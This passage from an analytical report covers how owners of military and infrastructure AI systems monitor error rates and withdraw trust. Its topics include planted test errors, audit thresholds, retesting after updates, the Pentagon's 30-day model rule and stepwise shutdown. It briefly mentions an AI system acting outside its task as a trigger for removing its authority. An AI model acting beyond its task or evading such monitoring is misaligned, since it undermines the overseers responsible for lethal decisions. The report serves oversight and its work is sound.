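Ventura and colleagues also tested whether telling people about an AI system's limitations improves their trust in it. They asked 418 people in Britain, who were not medical experts, to judge an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a picture of the areas that influenced it and a reliability score, which showed how closely the image resembled the training data. One group also learned beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction.

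The warning made no clear difference to people's overall trust in the system after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier attitudes. It affected ratings of individual predictions, but inconsistently and mainly in comparison with a group that had received very little information. The researchers also found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues found that the particular cases people saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the warning did, and took this as a sign that people responded to the quality of the predictions. But part of this result follows from how they measured calibration, which was as the distance between a person's trust and the system's performance on those cases. Someone who always reports 70% trust is 10 points off if the system gets 80% of the cases right and 30 points off if it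 gets 40% right, without responding to the quality of the predictions in either case.

The study measured what people said, not whether they acted on the predictions, and trained operators might make better use of a warning than the public. A warning about blurred images is also hard to apply when nobody knows how much blur is too much. A rule such as "don't use this detector when visibility is below two kilometres" requires less judgment, and software can enforce it. Vendors should still state limitations because it takes little effort, but owners shouldn't rely on that as a safeguard.

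### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who has already seen an AI's yellow box around a vehicle can't judge the vehicle independently. Some designs therefore make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this and similar designs reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so operators may look for ways around them.

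Participants in the aircraft experiment already answered this way, before they received any advice. They may therefore have followed wrong advice less often than people using a system like Maven, which puts its boxes on the screen immediately. The design may also have encouraged participants to defend their first answer and reject good advice, although there was no comparison group that saw the advice first to test this.

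Independent answers are most useful if a disagreement leads to another check. Suppose the AI misidentifies 10% of vehicles and an analyst misidentifies 16%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23% of vehicles, and sending these to a second analyst would expose 84% of the AI's errors. Both will agree on a wrong answer for 1.6% of vehicles. Good camouflage may fool both, so the real share of shared errors is probably higher.

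If analysts had to judge every vehicle before seeing the detector's output, armies would lose most of the speed they buy detectors for. A targeting cell could require this only for proposed strikes and a random sample of other outputs. An infrastructure owner could do the same for changes that are hard to reverse, such as shutting down a generator, and let operators see routine forecasts immediately.

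### Planted test errors

Airports have long inserted images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert. Planted errors can also make failures less rare for people reviewing an AI system's outputs. If the system makes one error in 1,000 outputs and a supervisor plants another 20, the reviewer encounters about one error in 50 outputs. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short periods with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. That evidence comes from visual search, so it may not apply to a reviewer judging a long intelligence report.

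Planted errors should include both kinds of mistake. To test for commissions, a supervisor can put a box around a harmless truck. To test for omissions, which the aircraft experiments could not measure, the supervisor can remove the box from a known launcher. The test should also include cases where the AI is right but a hurried person would probably disagree. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything suspicious would get an excellent score.

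The owner can use the results to estimate r from the organisation's own staff. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 70%, but his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Combining several reviewers' results would narrow this range. The estimate will still be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, so supervisors should copy errors the system has made.

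Tests of operators must never send a planted target to a weapon or let a planted alarm shut down a working plant. Airport software that shows screeners images of fake weapons tells them the image was planted as soon as they respond or fail to respond, but a targeting system may pass an approved target to another unit within seconds. Supervisors of targeting systems should therefore test reviewers with recorded video on a separate training network, even if the reviewers then know they are being tested and do better than usual.

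## Watching a fielded system and withdrawing trust

Planted errors test how well people review a system's output. The system's own error rate can also change after release, because the weather, the enemy or the software changes. Its owner therefore has to keep measuring that rate and be ready to rely on the system less.

### The routine after release

The owner first needs a log of every output, with the input, the confidence score, the software version, what the operator did, and the correct answer once it is known. The owner needs the version to calculate a separate error rate for each model, because a rate that combines last month's model with this month's doesn't show how often either one is wrong.

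Auditors then draw a random sample of outputs and compare each one with evidence the system didn't use, such as a newer satellite image or the worn part itself. The sample needs to be random because staff mostly notice the obvious errors. It should also include cases the system didn't flag. In the first launcher district, the detector missed 10 launchers among 820 unflagged vehicles, so a random sample of 200 from all 1,000 vehicles would include only about two of them. Auditors get a better estimate of misses by sampling unflagged vehicles separately.

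The owner can watch for distribution shift without knowing any correct answers. Software can compare today's share of night images, or today's number of flags, with those in the test period. The launcher detector flagged 180 of 1,000 vehicles in the first district and 108 in the second, a drop too large to be chance. But its error rates were the same in both districts, and the number of flags fell because launchers were rarer in the second. A shift is therefore a reason for an extra audit rather than proof of a fault. These comparisons would also miss a new paint pattern on a few launchers, because it would hardly change any average.

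Staff should also report near misses, the errors that someone caught before they did harm. If a check catches 80% of errors, there are four near misses for every error that gets through, so counting them gives an earlier warning than counting accidents. People report more freely to someone who can't punish them, which is why confidential reports in American aviation go to NASA rather than the regulator. Near misses may fall because the system has improved or because reviewers have stopped looking, and planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them can help show which.

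### How many errors should raise an alarm

Suppose the owner accepts an error rate of 2%, and auditors check 200 outputs a month. At that rate, they should find about 4 errors a month, and they will find 10 or more in only 0.7% of audits, so 10 errors is a sensible level for an alarm.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 200 outputs | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.7% |
| 4% | 8 | 28% |
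| 5% | 10 | 55% |
| 8% | 16 | 96% |

Twelve monthly audits have about a 9% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the first response to an alarm should be modest, such as a larger audit and more checking in the meantime.

The table also shows that it would take three to four of these audits, on average, to catch a doubling of the error rate. If the system produces 100 outputs a day, the doubling adds about 60 errors a month, or roughly 210 before the alarm is raised. Auditing 1,000 outputs a month, with the alarm at 32 errors, would catch a doubling about 92% of the time and cut the extra errors to about 65.

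Some errors, such as nominating a school as a target, should trigger action immediately, even if the month's error total has not reached 10.

### When errors are too rare to count

An audit of 200 outputs finds no errors 82% of the time if the system's error rate is 0.1%, and 13% of the time if the rate has risen tenfold to 1%. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a very reliable system is still very reliable.

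If the error rate rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, an audit of 1,000 outputs with the alarm set at 5 errors would catch the rise 97% of the time. An audit would need roughly 20,000 outputs to catch a doubling to 0.2% about 90% of the time.

A random audit can miss rare wrongful strikes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data that put the war in Iran at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If 0.125% of them had been wrong, the rate allowed by the earlier threshold for strike nominations, about 16 would have been wrongful. A random audit of 200 strikes would have had only a 22% chance of including at least one of those.

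Auditors can find rare errors faster by checking outputs that are more likely to be wrong, such as those with low confidence, unfamiliar inputs or a conflict with another source. Errors will be more common in these outputs than in the system's outputs overall, so auditors still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

### When nobody learns the truth

Acting on an AI system's output can destroy the evidence of whether the output was right. A crew that replaces a generator part after every alert never sees whether the part would have failed. An engineer can recover some of this evidence by inspecting the removed parts. After a military strike, there may be nothing left to inspect, and the site may be in enemy territory.

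Suppose auditors examine 200 strikes, establish the truth about 120 and find 3 errors. The error rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 1.5%, if the other 80 strikes were all correct, to 41.5%, if they were all wrong. Reporting it as 2.5% (3 out of 120) assumes that the unresolved strikes resemble the resolved ones, but they may not, because investigators can reach some places more easily than others. A targeting cell should therefore keep an "unknown" category in its audits. Leaving that category out was one way the Army made the Patriot's record look better than the evidence justified.

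A better approach is for a separate team to audit a random sample of nominations before anyone acts on them, checking each against fresh imagery and other databases while the site is still standing. This works well for buildings but less well for launchers, which may drive off. For launchers, the cell may have to rely on recorded video of vehicles that someone later identified.

Software can't easily replace these checks. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that continually compares estimates of the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and steps in when they differ too much. The paper reports a trial of 15 sessions on hiring, finance and legal tasks. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark and then changed according to an observer's judgement rather than measured accuracy. The chatbot was meant to step in more readily when the stakes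 were higher, but it didn't. It also used explanations to reduce overtrust, although in all six cases observed it was correcting the answer that narrowed the gap. The experiment is small and far from military use, but it suggests that software for monitoring trust during use could itself need calibrating.

If the owner can't check the accuracy of enough outputs, months without complaints shouldn't count as successful trials. The owner should limit the system to the uses that its pre-release tests supported.

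### What an update does to earlier evidence

Retraining can introduce new errors, so an update can void old evidence, but not every change requires a complete new test.

| Change | Sensible retest |
|---|---|
| Security fix outside the model | Confirm that stored inputs still give the same outputs |
| New sensitivity setting | Recalculate both error rates from stored scores, then check that staff can handle the new number of flags |
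| New camera or data feed | Test with the new equipment in each condition |
| Model retrained on more images | Replay all stored cases, then run new trials in the conditions where errors do most harm |
| Different language model, or new tools for an AI agent | Full retest of every task |
| New region, season or enemy tactic | Full retest for that condition, even though the software is the same |

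Replaying stored cases through a new version takes little work because auditors only need to examine the cases where it disagrees with the old one. Suppose the old detector made 40 errors on 2,000 vehicles whose identity auditors have since established. The new version gives a different answer on 40 of the vehicles, and is right on 25 and wrong on 15. It makes 30 errors in total, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%.

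That improvement could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about 8% of the time. The conditions in which the 15 new errors occurred also matter. If most of them were in snow, a unit in the mountains should keep the old version.

A vendor that runs a language model on its own servers might change it without telling anyone. An operator can check for this by sending the same set of questions every morning and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Some answers vary at random even when the model hasn't changed, so the operator should ask each question several times and look for a change in how often the answer is right.

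### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

The Pentagon now has a deadline that leaves little time for such tests. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda of 9 January 2026 that set out a plan to adopt AI at "wartime speed". One requires the department to give troops the latest frontier models, the most capable on the market, within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

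The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the Pentagon's own requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, but not those set by law. Many of the Pentagon's AI safeguards are not set by law. In an NPR article, the official who directed GAO's review of the 2021 responsible-AI guidelines described them as a memo, not a department instruction.

On 5 June the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 reinforced this approach. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and again required new models within a month. One of its four pillars was assurance, meaning that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follows the law, but it didn't name an office to provide that assurance or direct any funding to it. The White House ordered yearly reviews of the autonomous weapons directive because AI capabilities change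 quickly, but a model could arrive and become obsolete between two reviews.

Hegseth argued for speed in a January speech, calling staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable and saying the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He also complained, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that too much data is stuck in separate programmes where nobody else can use it. He has a point, since an analyst's notes about the school in Minab were in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, gives the armed services 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data. Better access to data would also help auditors.

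Delaying a better model also causes errors, which testers can overlook. Suppose a cell handles 50 outputs a day with a model that is wrong 2% of the time, and a new model would be wrong 1% of the time. During a 60-day test, the old model would make 30 more errors than the new one. But if the new model turns out to be wrong 5% of the time in this theatre, using it for those 60 days would cause 90 more errors than keeping the old one. Skipping the test therefore reduces expected errors only if the chance that the new model is the better one exceeds 75%.

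Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, and say that many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago. But they object that it hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. Older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and keep changing, which makes testing once before release obsolete. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so its figures describe older models, but a commander still couldn't assume that a new model is equally reliable at every task.

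On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match. If each company released a new model every three months, evaluators would receive 32 a year and have two or three under test at any time. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which suggests that setting a deadline doesn't make the work go faster. Haste can also backfire, because operators who don't know how a model fails may learn to avoid it.

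Whether 30 days is enough depends on the task. A cell that runs a new detector silently on 50 vehicles a day would have 1,500 trials after 30 days. If the trials were independent and had no errors, they would support 99.8% reliability, just short of the 99.875% in the strike example. But a maintenance model that warns of failures 30 days ahead would have almost no confirmed results by then. A language model that does twenty different jobs would need separate trials for each.

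The strategy left the details of how to meet the deadline to later guidance. That guidance could let units use a new model within 30 days for drafting, where errors do little harm and units would get most of the benefit of speed. For targeting, where an error could kill, they would keep using the old model while they continue testing the new one.

### The office for responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, says the Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed up AI adoption across the Pentagon by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

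GAO found that the office faced workforce and collaboration problems. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI as of February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council for sharing problems and solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon reported difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased.

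The division has three staff, and the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February. The division mainly provides guidance, which the armed services and agencies carry out, so its vacancies don't prove that nobody is watching a particular system. The GAO survey is more direct evidence that some systems may go unmonitored. Three of ten officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system, even though six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

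GAO also notes that the January strategy defined responsible AI as using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That definition doesn't cover error rates, but the strategy called for metrics of how new AI affects missions. These metrics could support monitoring if they include errors as well as speed.

The Pentagon agreed to address the staff shortage and define the council's role, but it had done neither by 22 October, according to the NPR article on KJZZ. The operational test office has also had cuts, so the Pentagon has fewer people to examine models while it is adopting them faster.

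### Withdrawing trust in steps

An owner who can only leave a system on or switch it off will probably leave it on too long, because switching it off disrupts everything at once. Smaller steps make it easier to act on early evidence.

| Step | What changes | Possible trigger | Who should be able to order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower use | Staff use the system only where its record is good | Errors cluster in snow or at one site | Shift supervisor or unit commander |
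| Mandatory checking | Someone compares every output with separate evidence before acting | An audit of 200 finds 10 errors | Any operator for their own work, a supervisor for the whole shift |
| Advice only | The system can no longer change settings or send orders itself | It acts outside its task, or makes errors too fast to check | The operator on duty |
| Shutdown | Staff work without it | Signs of tampering, or an error that could kill | The operator on duty, who reports it at once |

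A targeting tool that already only advises needs a different third step. It could hide its recommendations until the analyst has recorded a judgment.

Mandatory checking requires staff. If a system produces 600 outputs a day and each check takes five minutes, the checks take 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in eight-hour shifts. A site with two people available can check only 192 outputs a day, so it also has to narrow the system's use.

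Operators should be able to reduce reliance on a system immediately, but restoring it should require evidence and the approval of someone senior who doesn't run the programme. Otherwise a crew could switch the system back on because its queue is growing. After a repair, the system should return to use one step at a time, and the count of successes should restart at each step.

In combat, shutting down a system can itself lead to deaths, for example if a missile battery stops defending a base. Commanders should therefore decide in advance which functions a crew may stop on its own authority and what will replace them. The vendor should report a fault at once, but the owner should control whether the system is shut down, as CISA and its partners recommend for industrial systems.

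A systematic failure can affect every site, so whoever finds it first should alert a central authority that can order all sites to take the same step. The order has to be specific. In 1991 the US Army warned Patriot crews about very long run times but didn't tell them how many hours were too long.

### Keeping people able to take over

None of these steps works if staff no longer know how to do the job without AI. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode operators' manual skills. An owner can prevent this by having staff work some shifts by hand while the AI system runs without showing them its output. If a control room with three shifts a day did this on one shift in ten, each of its five crews would get a turn about every two and a half weeks. These shifts would also measure how well people do the task and provide independent human answers to compare with the system's.

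Some of these shifts should be busy, because a quiet night would make manual work look easier than it is. The owner also has to keep the equipment, such as conventional controllers and paper maps, and train new staff who have never worked without AI.

Drills without the AI system should measure how much of the usual work people can do by hand. If a utility's crews can manage 40% of their tasks, managers can decide beforehand which tasks must continue. Some military units could do far less. A 20-person cell using Maven matched the work of a cell of more than 2,000 people. Without Maven, it might do about 1% of that work, so a commander who withdraws trust from Maven also has to accept far fewer targets or find many more people.
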